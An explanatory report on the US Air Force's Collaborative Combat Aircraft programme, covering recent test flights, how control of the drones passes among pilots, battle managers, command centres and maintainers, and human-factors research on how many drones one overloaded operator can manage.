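The US Air Force will first pair its CCAs with the F-22, which has only one seat, so anyone commanding a drone from the cockpit will also be flying the fighter. D'Urso reports that the service calls the F-22 the programme's "threshold platform" and is considering the F-16, F-35A, F-15E and F-15EX for later. The Air Force wants to divide control of the drone during each flight among maintainers, command centres, air traffic controllers and several kinds of aircraft, so the F-22 pilot would command it for only part of the flight.

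### From prototypes to production

The Air Force has ordered both of its competing designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury (YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A as prototypes). It awarded the contracts four months early, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, which gives a target of more than 150 combat-ready aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that by December 2026 the service was aiming for at least 500 by 2032.

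The Air Force would find it hard to rely on one kind of controller for its CCAs. It has roughly 180 F-22s, so 500 CCAs would mean nearly three for every F-22, even if all the fighters were in the air at once. Unless other aircraft and ground crews control some of the CCAs, many will have no controller nearby.

### Different controllers for different phases

The U.S. Air Force's 2026 briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* has one slide on who controls a CCA and when. The Air Force calls the scheme "roles-based C2" (command and control). The slide consists mostly of labels, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

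| Phase | Who has the role | What the role probably involves |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Maintenance personnel | Preparing the drone, loading its plan and sending it off |
| Whole flight | Command centres | Watching where every drone is, without necessarily giving orders |
| Mission | "Multiple platforms" | Assigning tasks from a fighter or another aircraft |
| Near the airfield | Air traffic control, or autonomy that someone monitors | Fitting the drone in among other traffic and landing it |

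The slide contrasts the direct control of a Reaper with the way controllers will command a CCA. They will give it "intent-based commands" and monitor the results, so that teams of drones are "battle managed" rather than "flown".

A flight under this scheme needs at least two handovers, one after launch and one before landing, and more if several aircraft command the drone in turn. Everyone can plan for the first and last handovers before takeoff because they happen at a known stage of the flight. The ones in between are much harder to plan because they depend on the fighting. The 2018 proposal put the pilot ahead of the battle manager, but the slides don't rank the "multiple platforms".

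When maintainers can launch the drone, a small airfield doesn't need a pilot or a launch crew. The maintainer also becomes the outgoing controller in the first handover. Maintainers know things about the aircraft that a fighter pilot 100 miles away does not, such as which fault they cleared an hour ago or which setting they changed to clear it. These details can matter a lot, as they did when the Hunter drone crashed after a maintenance worker left its autopilot off.

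The command centre could notice when nobody is controlling a drone, which the other controllers can't do. If a pilot and a battle manager each think the other has the drone, someone at the centre who watches every drone could see that it has had no orders for ten minutes. The drone would have to keep reporting its position over a long-distance link, which an enemy might detect or jam, so the centre may have to do without the reports over defended territory.

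Near the airfield, air traffic controllers normally give instructions to a pilot, who can refuse them if, for example, the aircraft is too short of fuel to circle for another 20 minutes. When nobody is aboard, either the drone's software or the person monitoring it has to recognise an unsafe instruction. That person then needs the right to overrule the instruction and a working link to the drone at that moment. The slides don't specify who that person would be.

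The U.S. Air Force briefing lists "stovepiped training systems" and "restrictive guidance" among the cultural obstacles to building a large CCA force. Both would hinder this scheme. The service trains maintainers, pilots and battle managers separately, yet each would take over an aircraft from one of the others.

### What the flights have shown

F-22 pilots practised with another drone before they commanded a real CCA. General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger has stood in for CCAs for more than five years, and in autumn 2025 an F-22 pilot commanded one from the cockpit with a tablet. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that the tablet worked with a computing module the Air Force had designed for adding new software to the F-22. The orders then went out over the fighter's communications.

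They repeated the exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California in February 2026. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* reports that the F-22 could send orders for tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes, a combat air patrol and an attack on an airborne threat. According to Military Times (2026), pilots are meant to delegate tactical tasks to drones while keeping command authority. The two MQ-20 flights showed that a pilot could send a useful range of orders without a rebuilt cockpit. They showed less about how a busy pilot copes with a second screen, which is a question for workload experiments.

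In April 2026 the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCAs, flew the YFQ-44A at Edwards in the exercise where airmen ran the drone from a ruggedised laptop. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) emphasises that operators led the flying at an early stage, when test crews would normally be in charge. They worked on routines for deploying, supplying and repairing the drone. Airmen did maintenance alongside Anduril technicians, and one airman checked an inert weapon before flight. The exercise supports the first row of the table above, since a small team with little equipment could get a CCA into the air and give it new tasks, but nobody reported passing control of the drone to another aircraft.

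The next test used an F-35 and an MQ-20. Singsit (2026), in *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*, describes a demonstration at Edwards with a data link that works beyond the line of sight. Such a link could let a fighter pilot command a drone far ahead, beyond the horizon. But the F-35 stayed on the ground, according to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials*, which dates the test to May, so the fighter was in effect a ground station. The test examined whether orders could get from an F-35 to a drone in flight, but not whether a pilot could give them while flying and manoeuvring against an enemy.

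CCAs and crewed fighters flew together in the summer. At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the Experimental Operations Unit flew the YFQ-44A for several days alongside fighters that the Air Force did not identify. AIN connects the exercise to the Pentagon's plan to spread aircraft across many small bases. D'Urso reports that the fighter pilots did not command the drones in the summer's first flights together. Anduril said at the time that it had tested the equipment and software for pilots to do so, both in the laboratory and on the aircraft, and expected live demonstrations within weeks or months.

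The live demonstration was the F-22 flight of early October 2026. The YFQ-44A's mission autonomy turned the pilot's orders into what the Air Force called dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Stassis quotes the Air Force as calling this "airborne tactical command and in-flight control". The flight is the first on the list in which an airborne fighter pilot commanded an actual CCA, and the best evidence so far that control from the cockpit works. It involved a single drone, and no one has published a measure of how much of the pilot's attention it took.

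*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that, a month later, Shield AI's mission autonomy program, Hivemind, let several CCAs fly in formation and carry out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Flying as a group makes handovers more complicated. If four drones have divided a job among themselves and one is handed to another controller, the remaining three have to divide the job again, and their controller needs to know how they did it.

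Public accounts of these flights describe no handover in the air between two identified controllers, though the October flight probably included one. Someone on the ground presumably launched the YFQ-44A, gave the F-22 pilot control once it was airborne, and took control back for the landing. That would be a planned handover between cooperating controllers, much like the one from the ground to the E-7A in Australia. Nothing suggests that a US fighter pilot has yet passed a CCA to a battle manager, or that a command centre has taken control of one away from a pilot.

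The Air Force has a chance to try this in Emerald Flag, an exercise that began in December and usually concentrates on networks and command. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida to take part. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, said in September that the exercise would be the unit's first live demonstration of a complete attack chain with CCAs. Trevithick and Altman quote one of the more basic questions he hoped to answer: "Does the button I push to say ‘target’ work properly?" The Air Force has not said that a handover is one of the exercise's goals.

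### The argument over the cockpit

The flights have mostly tested the fighter pilot as controller. There is a serious case for the command centre too, and CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* sets out both. CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and three of the four people who wrote the paper in 2024 were serving colonels. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

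1. Air forces want their aircraft to react quickly to local surprises, and they also want to concentrate many aircraft on one objective. An arrangement that is good for one tends to be worse for the other.
2. The flight leader in the cockpit is better placed to react, because that pilot sees the change first and has the quickest link to the drones.
3. The command centre is better placed to concentrate force, because it has the widest view and already does most of the planning.
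4. Some missions depend more on reacting and others on concentrating.
5. The choice of controller should therefore depend on the mission.

To apply this, CSIS imagines a war against an equally capable enemy and works through several types of mission.

| Mission | Who should control the drones | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter sweep, or attack on air defences | Flight leader | The enemy's reactions are hard to predict |
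| Defence against aircraft and missiles over a wide area | Radar aircraft or command centre | The drones have to work with ships and missile batteries |
| Planned attack on supply lines | Command centre | The drones have to fit in with long-range missiles and other strikes |
| Search for moving targets on the ground | Flight leader | Nobody knows beforehand where the targets will be |
| Support for troops in contact with the enemy | A controller on the ground with the troops | That person can see the fighting |

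The last row adds joint terminal attack controllers, who were missing from the 2018 proposal. These specialists accompany ground troops and direct air strikes by radio. CSIS suggests that they might take control of CCAs directly, in which case a pilot could hand the drone over to a controller on the ground who has a portable radio and may be taking cover.

The table is a sensible starting point, but it is based on judgement. CSIS did not run the imaginary war as a war game or measure how any controller performed, and the paper calls for that work. Military history offers some support, such as the harm caused by the lack of coordination between US services in the Korean War. But that history concerns crewed aircraft, whose pilots can use their own judgement when orders stop making sense.

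The first premise is probably too strong for drones with good mission autonomy. A command centre could assign eight drones to support a sweep until 15:00 and require them to stay west of a river. The flight leader could then direct them within those limits. US Air Force doctrine already describes a similar division for crewed aircraft, with centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. The command centre and the flight leader would have different rights over the same drone, and much of the time they would not need to compete for control.

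The second premise holds only if the pilot has attention to spare. CSIS recognises this and wants drones that can act on a pilot's general intent, because otherwise they would add to the workload of an overwhelmed pilot. But as the drones do more for themselves, it matters less whether their controller is nearby.

As for the third premise, a command centre that plans well can't necessarily react well. Its main product is the air tasking order, a daily document that assigns aircraft to missions. Staff produce it in a six-stage cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results. Redirecting a drone in the next five minutes is different work. The centre also needs long-distance links. CSIS assumes that both sides in its imaginary war can still support their forces from space and cyberspace, even after large exchanges of attacks there. If China's forces disrupt networks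 as heavily as the Mitchell Institute expects, that assumption is too favourable to the command centre.

The fourth premise causes the most trouble for anyone designing a handover, because missions change in flight. If control depends on the type of mission, each change may require a new controller. The handover would then come when everybody is busiest, because something has just gone wrong.

### Taking drones away from a pilot

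In an example from CSIS, a squadron of F-35s is flying a sweep, looking for enemy aircraft to destroy, with CCAs alongside. A command post then learns that a squadron of advanced enemy fighters is heading for a "high-value air asset", the military term for an aircraft such as a tanker or a radar plane. The asset is hundreds of miles away, and its escorts will probably lose. The commander overrides the daily plan and sends the CCAs to protect it. The F-35s continue the sweep at greater risk.

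In this example the commander of the air operations centre should have the final say on reassigning the drones, because the commander is responsible for the whole air campaign and can compare the loss of a radar plane with the danger to the F-35s. The flight leader can't make that comparison and has an understandable interest in keeping the drones.

The commander's staff could radio the flight leader and ask for the drones, or redirect them at once with an override like the one in STANAG 4586. An override is quicker and works when the pilot can't answer. But the staff shouldn't necessarily use it, because the flight leader may know why a drone shouldn't be redirected. The drone may have just fired a missile that still needs updates on the target's position, and the missile may miss if the drone turns away. The drone may also be the only thing between an F-35 and an enemy fighter.

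Asking the flight leader first makes sense when the drones are far from the threatened aircraft, because it adds little to the time they need to get there. Drones flying at 900 kilometres an hour would take about 32 minutes to reach an aircraft 300 miles away. Giving the flight leader one minute to reply, or to finish an attack, would add only about 3%. An enemy flying at the same speed would also cover 300 miles in 32 minutes, so if one minute decided the outcome, the drones would probably have arrived too late anyway. If the drones were only three minutes away, the extra minute would matter far more and the case for an immediate override would be stronger.

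A flight leader who loses the drones can lose most of the group's missiles. In another of its sweep examples, CSIS pairs two F-35s with four CCAs each. If each fighter carries four air-to-air missiles and each drone carries two, the group has 24 missiles with the drones and 8 without them.

| Drones taken | Missiles left | Share of the original 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 100% |
| Four | 16 | 67% |
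| All eight | 8 | 33% |

Besides missiles, the fighters lose the jammers that some of the drones in that example carry, and they may lose drones that were watching airspace their own radars aren't covering. The pilots may also have chosen their route expecting drones to fly ahead of them. CSIS has the F-35s continue the sweep, but a flight leader with a third of the missiles and no jamming might reasonably want to turn back. Whoever takes the drones should therefore tell the flight leader in the same message whether the original mission still stands.

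The same paper also gives an example that favours control from the cockpit. A flight leader on a sweep meets more enemy aircraft than expected, and orders the CCAs to jam and harass them while the F-35s withdraw and consult a radar aircraft or the command centre. If both situations arose at once, the flight leader would need the drones to cover a retreat just as the commander wanted to send them 300 miles away. CSIS would give control to the cockpit on a sweep and to the command centre when a high-value aircraft is in danger, but it has no rule for when both conditions apply.

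One workable rule would let the commander take drones from a pilot only after short notice, unless the commander declares an emergency. During that time the pilot could object or finish an attack, but not refuse indefinitely. The commander could also leave the pilot with some of the drones. Before takeoff, the squadron and the command centre would need to agree on the length of the notice and the minimum number of drones the pilots must keep.

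If the centre can't reach the pilot, it may have to act without an answer. The drones are still flying next to the F-35s, though, so each could send a short message over the local link saying that it is leaving and when. This would work even when the centre has a satellite connection to the drones but none to the fighter. Without that message, a pilot could look for cover from a drone that left several minutes ago.

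It would make sense for a battle manager near the threatened aircraft, or one of its escort pilots, to take control when the drones arrive, because the commander has a campaign to run and a centre far from the fight has a slow link. The retasking then involves two handovers, from the flight leader to the centre and from the centre to the new controller. Between the handovers, the drones spend half an hour crossing a war zone, perhaps with nobody watching them closely. The centre has to know whether they may defend themselves on the way, and what they will do if their next controller is shot down before they arrive.

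### Control from a tanker

In 2023 General Charles Q. Brown, then the Air Force's chief of staff, suggested that not only fighter pilots but also crews aboard tankers and radar aircraft might control CCAs. These crews are closer to the drones than a command centre is, and their aircraft are large enough to carry someone whose only job is to control the drones.

Controlling the aircraft from a radar plane is the more familiar idea, but the US fleet of radar planes is shrinking. A newer idea is to put controllers aboard tankers. The Air Force has hundreds of tankers, and they already fly wherever its fighters go. A tanker at cruising altitude could also relay orders from a centre on the ground. Since air forces keep tankers well back from the fighting, a controller aboard one would have a better chance of surviving than the flight leader.

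But a tanker doesn't have a radar aircraft's view of the battle, so its controller would depend on information from others. Its crew trains to refuel aircraft, and a drone controller would be an extra person with a different job. Trevithick and Altman note that the present YFQ-42 and YFQ-44 can't refuel in flight, so the drones would have no other reason to come near the tanker.

Tankers are also high-value aircraft of the kind the CCAs left the sweep to protect. If enemy fighters approach, a controller aboard a tanker has a strong personal reason to call the drones back, even if the F-35s need them more. So does a battle manager in a threatened E-7. This is a good argument for letting someone aboard neither the threatened aircraft nor the F-35s decide which of them gets the drones.

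### When the software changes hands

So far, a handover has meant a change in who gives the orders. A CCA could also keep the same controller but change the software that carries out the orders. The Air Force buys its mission autonomy separately from the aircraft, and programs from Anduril, Shield AI and RTX, the parent company of Collins Aerospace, have all flown on CCAs. A government-owned set of rules, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, specifies how the programs connect to the aircraft, so that one company's program can run on another's drone.

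The U.S. Air Force has approved six companies to supply this software. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, have contracts for the first of two six-month contests, and the service plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It can still license a program from any of the six throughout the six-year contract. Two aircraft designs and six suppliers make twelve possible combinations, before counting the different versions of each program.

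An aircraft that carried two programs could change between them in the air. One might be better at searching for ships and the other at air combat, or the second might be a backup in case the first failed. The change resembles a handover between people, and it would need similar steps:

1. The basic flight-control software, which stays the same throughout, puts the aircraft into a safe and predictable state, such as a level orbit.
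2. The outgoing program passes on the current task, the boundaries the drone must respect, the aircraft it is tracking and any orders it has not finished.
3. The incoming program checks that it can carry out each of these, and reports any that it can't.
4. The flight-control software stops accepting commands from the old program and starts accepting them from the new one.
5. The controller receives the name and version of the program now running.

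The second step is the difficult one. Suppose the first program has tracked an unknown aircraft for ten minutes and classified it as hostile from its movements. If the second program receives only the aircraft's position, that classification is lost. It may also receive the label "hostile" without the reasons, and then treat a tentative classification as a firm one. The shared rules can standardise the label's format, but they can't ensure that the two companies' engineers set the same standard of evidence for applying it.

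The controller needs to know which program is running because the same order can produce different behaviour. When ordered to patrol an area, a drone running one program might leave its orbit to investigate any unidentified aircraft within 60 kilometres, while a drone running another might stay in its orbit until told to investigate. Both are reasonable ways to patrol. But a pilot who has trained with the first program and is unknowingly commanding the second will wait for the drone to investigate while the drone waits for an order. This could mislead a controller in much the same way as the condition lever did at Nogales.

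A change of program may also alter what the drone does when it loses its link. If the fallback behaviour is part of the mission autonomy, one company's program might send the drone home after two minutes without a link, while another's might continue the task for ten minutes. The controller should see the new setting before the change takes effect. Keeping the fallback behaviour in the flight-control software would be safer still, because a change of program can't affect it there.

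Changing programs is more complicated when drones fly in a group. The CCAs that flew in formation in November used Hivemind to coordinate. If one drone in such a group changes to another company's program, it may still follow its controller's commands but no longer divide up the work in the same way as the others. Changing the whole group at once avoids this but puts every drone in a holding orbit at the same time, which is risky near an enemy.

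A drone's program and its controller should not change at the same time where possible. A battle manager who takes over a drone and sees it turn unexpectedly has to work out whether the pilot left it with an unfinished order. If the program has also just changed, the new program could be the cause instead, and the battle manager has very little time to decide which it is. The outgoing controller knows what the drone was doing before, so they should watch the new program for a minute or two before handing over.

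That won't be possible if the first program crashes while the link is jammed and the backup starts by itself. In that case the drone should report the change as soon as a link returns, and whoever answers should have to acknowledge it before giving a new task.

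## Experiments with overloaded operators

In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey warned about the mental load on operators and said that the controls for CCAs should be like a phone, complex inside but simple to use. Trevithick adds that the Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs it expects one person to manage. Past proposals range from three to eight drones per fighter.

Pilots have controlled fewer drones in flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force Advances Human-Machine Teaming With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2025) describes a training event in Florida at which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot commanded only one CCA.

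In the 2018 proposal, an overloaded pilot passes control of the drone to an air battle manager. This helps only if the handover takes less of the pilot's attention than keeping control of the drone would.

### Fan-out

In research on ground robots, fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich proposed this measure and two related ones in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Attention demand is the share of the operator's attention that a robot takes.

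Suppose a drone can patrol for 60 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and the operator takes 15 seconds to give one. During those 60 seconds, the operator has time to deal with four other drones, which makes five in all:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60 / 15 + 1 = 5

Each drone takes 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20% of the operator's attention, so five drones take all of it.

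A fighter pilot can't give drones full attention. If flying and fighting take 60% of it, the remaining 40% is enough for two such drones. With eight, the pilot could give each only 5%, or one 15-second instruction every five minutes. Each drone would then go 285 seconds without help, flying about 71 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour. With three drones, each would go about 98 seconds without help. The argument over how many drones one pilot can control is therefore largely about how long the mission autonomy can work unaided.

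The formula also assumes that the operator attends to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds for attention, the result falls from five to 60 / 30 + 1 = 3. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another or has not noticed that it needs attention.

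Even the revised figure is an upper limit. It applies to identical drones doing independent jobs, while CCAs escorting a fighter have to work together. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance fell badly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. If each drone takes 20% of the operator's time, a full-time operator could handle three under that limit, before counting any waiting.

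Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimate how many robots one person can manage. *Fan-Out Revisited* separates neglect time into how long the robot can work alone and how long its operator thinks it can. If the drone above can last 60 seconds but its pilot checks it after 30, the pilot can manage only three drones (30 / 15 + 1). If the pilot waits 90 seconds, the drone needs help for the last 30. Someone who has just received an unfamiliar drone could easily make either mistake.

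### What operators fail to notice

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, in a simulated attack on air defences. Each person supervised four drones that flew themselves. The participants changed routes when something unexpected happened, made sure the drones reached their targets on time and answered questions from a simulated superior. They each did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time.

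The participants had one of four displays, with three people on each:

- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds

Problems that participants had not noticed caused most of the waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for dealing with a drone and 35 seconds for queues. Typically, a participant forgot to attack a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threatened area. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

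Including the waiting time reduced the predicted fan-out in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% reduction was for the software that fired by itself, so even operators with very little to do by hand lost track of their drones.

Unexpectedly, people using the display that warned of busy periods became fixated on smoothing out the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. In the harder session, drones queued for longer than with the plain timeline. Only three people used each display, so the evidence is weak, but it is a good reason to test any overload warning on busy people before putting it in a fighter.

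Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tested whether pilots know where their drones are. In a simulator at the Bundeswehr University Munich, five military helicopter pilots assigned 44 tasks to a group of drones that grew from one to seven. Eight times, the pilot received a message to look at a particular drone on the map, and cameras recorded how long the pilot's eyes took to find it.

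| Drones | Measurements | Median time to find the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s |

Shillig and colleagues conclude that the pilots' awareness appeared to get worse beyond two drones. The table gives this only limited support, because none of the differences was statistically significant and the pilots found the right drone among four almost as quickly as between two. The pilots weren't flying the helicopter during the test, so a pilot in combat would probably do worse.

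When pilots were unsure, they often looked first at the wrong drone, especially one they had recently commanded. A pilot in a hurry might make the same mistake when handing over a drone.

### Giving help only when it is needed

If pilots are overloaded for only part of a flight, a system could help them only during that part. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tried this in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* with 16 young adults, each supervising one drone and one ground robot. In five-minute missions, the participants identified targets from the drone, steered the robot around obstacles, answered radio calls and watched a map for icons that moved.

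The help was software that identified the drone's targets. In some missions nobody received it, in others everybody received it halfway through, and in the rest participants received it halfway through only if they had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes on the map. The results below are for the second half of the mission, except the workload ratings, which cover the whole mission.

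| | No help | Help for everybody | Help after poor performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The software clearly helped, but the case for giving it only to people who are struggling is weaker than it appears from the table, because almost everybody was struggling. Participants flew 64 missions under the third arrangement and received the software in 60 of them, at the same point as in the missions where everybody got it. Such a small difference in who received help seems unlikely to have raised the share of changes noticed from 43% to 58%. Perhaps people paid more attention when they knew the help depended on their performance, but the experiment did not test that.

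The software also stayed on until the end of each mission, so the experiment did not test the effect of removing help, which a pilot would experience each time a drone returned to their control.

Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, built a more elaborate assistant for helicopter crews who command drones. It has a list of every task the crew may have to do, with an estimate of how heavily each one uses the eyes, ears, hands, voice and mind. The assistant compares the mission plan with what the crew are looking at and touching to identify tasks they have neglected and predict when too many will coincide.

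The assistant then intervenes as little as possible. If the crew could handle a task they have neglected, the assistant only draws their attention to it. If they are too busy, it simplifies the work, for example by offering a solution they can accept by pressing one button. It takes over a task only when the crew can't cope and the risk is high.

In one simulated mission, the commander was busy with one drone and forgot to send another to scout the next part of the helicopter's route. The assistant predicted an overload, had the planning software propose the missing task, and accepted the proposal on the commander's behalf because time was short. The commander later rated this very helpful. In other cases the assistant lowered the landing gear just before touchdown.

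The crews reviewed 45 of the assistant's interventions. They found 87% useful and 78% well timed, and clearly understood what kind of help they were getting in 78%. Brand and Schulte had no comparison group flying without the assistant. The crews could rate only the help they received, so the figures leave out any overload that the assistant missed.

### How to tell that a pilot is overloaded

The simplest method is for the pilot to ask for help. Asking also signals consent, so no pilot loses control of a drone unexpectedly. But asking takes attention, and pilots who have stopped noticing things may not realise they need help. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the waiting occurred because operators did not know anything was wrong.

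Parasuraman and colleagues review the automatic methods, which appear below with the task-based prediction that Brand and Schulte used.

| Signal | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A set event, such as a missile warning | Simple, and crews can plan for it | Someone has to foresee the event, and it ignores how the pilot is coping |
| Worse performance | Measures how this pilot is doing now | Something has already gone wrong |
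| Too many tasks coming up | Can give help before the overload | Depends on a good model of the mission and the pilot |
| Changes in the body, such as heart rate or brain activity | Needs no action from the pilot | Other things can cause the same changes |

Performance is hard to measure quickly. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people received help if they noticed none or only one of four map changes. If each change is independent, someone who would notice 60% of changes over a long period would still receive help 18% of the time, and someone who would notice only 30% would go without it 35% of the time. A longer test would reduce both errors, but an overloaded pilot would then wait longer for help.

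Body signals have a different problem in a fighter, where a hard turn raises the pilot's heart rate whether or not the pilot is coping. Even a good detector would give many false alarms if overload is rare. As an invented example, suppose a pilot is overloaded for 5 minutes in every 100, and a detector detects 90% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 10% of the others. It would raise alarms in 4.5 overloaded minutes and 9.5 others, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

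The assistant in Munich requires a stronger reason for interventions that take more away from the crew. This is sensible, because a false alarm matters far more if the pilot loses a drone that was covering the fighter than if a symbol is highlighted on a map.

### When a handover saves attention

Suppose a drone takes 20% of a pilot's attention, and briefing the battle manager takes all of the pilot's attention for 30 seconds. Keeping the drone would cost the pilot 12 seconds of attention each minute. Counting from the start of the briefing, the handover pays for itself after:

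briefing time / share of attention = 30 / 0.2 = 150 seconds

If the fight is over in two minutes, the pilot would have done better to keep the drone. If the pilot wants it back afterwards and needs a 30-second briefing from the battle manager, the break-even time doubles to five minutes.

| Attention the drone takes | 5-second briefing | 30-second briefing | 60-second briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
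| 5% | 100 s | 10 min | 20 min |
| 10% | 50 s | 5 min | 10 min |
| 20% | 25 s | 150 s | 5 min |
| 40% | 13 s | 75 s | 150 s |

As mission autonomy improves, a drone takes less of the pilot's attention, so handing it over frees less of that attention. A pilot gains more from quickly handing over a drone that needs constant instructions, but such a drone is also the hardest for a battle manager to accept.

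The timing of the workload matters as well as the total, because a pilot has to do the work of handing over a drone before getting any relief. For example, a pilot might spend 60% of the available attention on the fighter and 20% on each of two drones. When a fight starts, the fighter alone needs 90%, so the total rises to 130%. Handing over one drone would still leave 110%, so the pilot has to hand over both. Two 30-second briefings would then occupy the pilot completely for the first minute of the fight.

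It is therefore much better to hand over a drone before the fight, when the pilot has more attention to spare than once missiles are in the air. If a second of attention during the fight is worth three seconds beforehand, then after only 50 seconds of fighting the handover has saved enough attention to make up for a 30-second briefing on the way. This favours triggering the handover by a prediction based on upcoming tasks, or at a set event such as the first radar contact, over waiting for the pilot's performance to fall.

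A shorter briefing would help too. The drone can send the battle manager its position, fuel, current task and pending orders without involving the pilot. The pilot would then only have to add information the software can't provide, such as "keep it north of me, I'm going to turn that way". If this takes five seconds, the handover becomes worthwhile after 25 seconds.

### The person who receives the drone

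The break-even calculation counts only the pilot's attention. A short briefing may just move the work to the battle manager, who has to find the drone on the map, work out what it is doing and decide whether its task still makes sense.

No published experiment appears to measure how well the receiver of a drone understands the situation after a handover. The closest is probably in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (2022). Roth and Schulte had military pilots in a helicopter simulator try an arrangement in which one person has primary use of the drones and others send requests for them. Planning software works out how each request could fit into the mission, and the primary user decides. Others can benefit from a drone without taking control of it, so no handover is needed, but their requests add to the primary user's work.

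Cummings and Mitchell could not measure how long an operator takes to get reoriented after switching tasks, as they had wanted to, because mouse movements showed when someone began working on a drone but not when that person understood its problem. Their operators had supervised all four drones from the start, so someone taking over a drone they had never seen would presumably take longer.

The display can make changes harder to notice. Parasuraman and colleagues cite an experiment by Durlach in which people noticed 79% of changes in icon positions on a military map, but only 37% when a window closed at the same moment. A handover is likely to open and close several windows on the battle manager's screen just when they need to see what is moving near the drone.

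One remedy would be for the battle manager to watch the drone for half a minute before accepting it. This does the pilot no harm if the pilot keeps control in the meantime and can manage the overload for that long.

The battle manager also needs spare attention. If each drone takes 20% of a person's time, someone with three drones is busy 60% of the time, and a fourth raises this to 80%, above the 70% at which performance tends to suffer. Pilots in the same fight are also likely to be overloaded at the same time. If four pilots each hand over two drones, the battle manager receives eight, but the fan-out formula gives a maximum of five.

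Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several operators sharing a group of robots and found evidence that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of it came from simulated operators. Still, it would make sense to keep some battle managers lightly loaded, though the spare capacity would look wasteful on a quiet day.

### Taking a drone without asking, and giving it back

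Asking an overloaded pilot for consent to transfer a drone adds to the overload. If software transfers the drone without asking, the pilot may not notice and may keep planning around it. A pilot who does notice may spend more attention finding out what happened than the drone had required.

As a compromise, the system could announce the transfer and go ahead unless the pilot objects. One of the displays in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment handled weapons this way. But silence can mean that the pilot agrees or that the pilot hasn't seen the message, and the second becomes more likely as the overload gets worse. Asking the pilot to accept the transfer by pressing one button is safer. The system could then transfer control without consent only when the pilot has stopped responding or when leaving the drone alone is clearly dangerous.

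Automatic transfers can also pass a drone rapidly back and forth. Suppose software takes away a drone whenever the pilot's workload rises above 80% and returns it when the workload drops below 80%. A pilot at 85% loses a drone that accounted for 20 percentage points, so the workload drops to 65%. The software then returns the drone, which raises the workload to 85% and triggers another transfer. With a 30-second briefing each way, every round trip takes up a minute of the pilot's attention.

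To prevent this, the workload threshold for returning the drone to the pilot must be lower than the threshold for taking it away, by more than the drone's own share of the pilot's workload. In this example, it must be below 80 − 20 = 60%. If the software waits until the pilot's workload falls to 50%, returning the drone raises it to 70%, which leaves some room for a temporary increase before the 80% threshold. A minimum time with the new controller would also help. The 150-second break-even time is a reasonable starting point, because any shorter transfer creates more work for the pilot than it saves.

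### Alternatives to a handover

A pilot can often reduce the workload without handing over the drone, most quickly by dropping a task. Ordering the drone to hold an orbit might take five seconds, and if the drone then needs no attention, the pilot makes up that time in 25 seconds, compared with 150 for a handover with a full briefing. Nobody else has to be available, and the pilot knows where the drone is. But the drone's task goes undone, and a drone circling near an enemy may not survive long.

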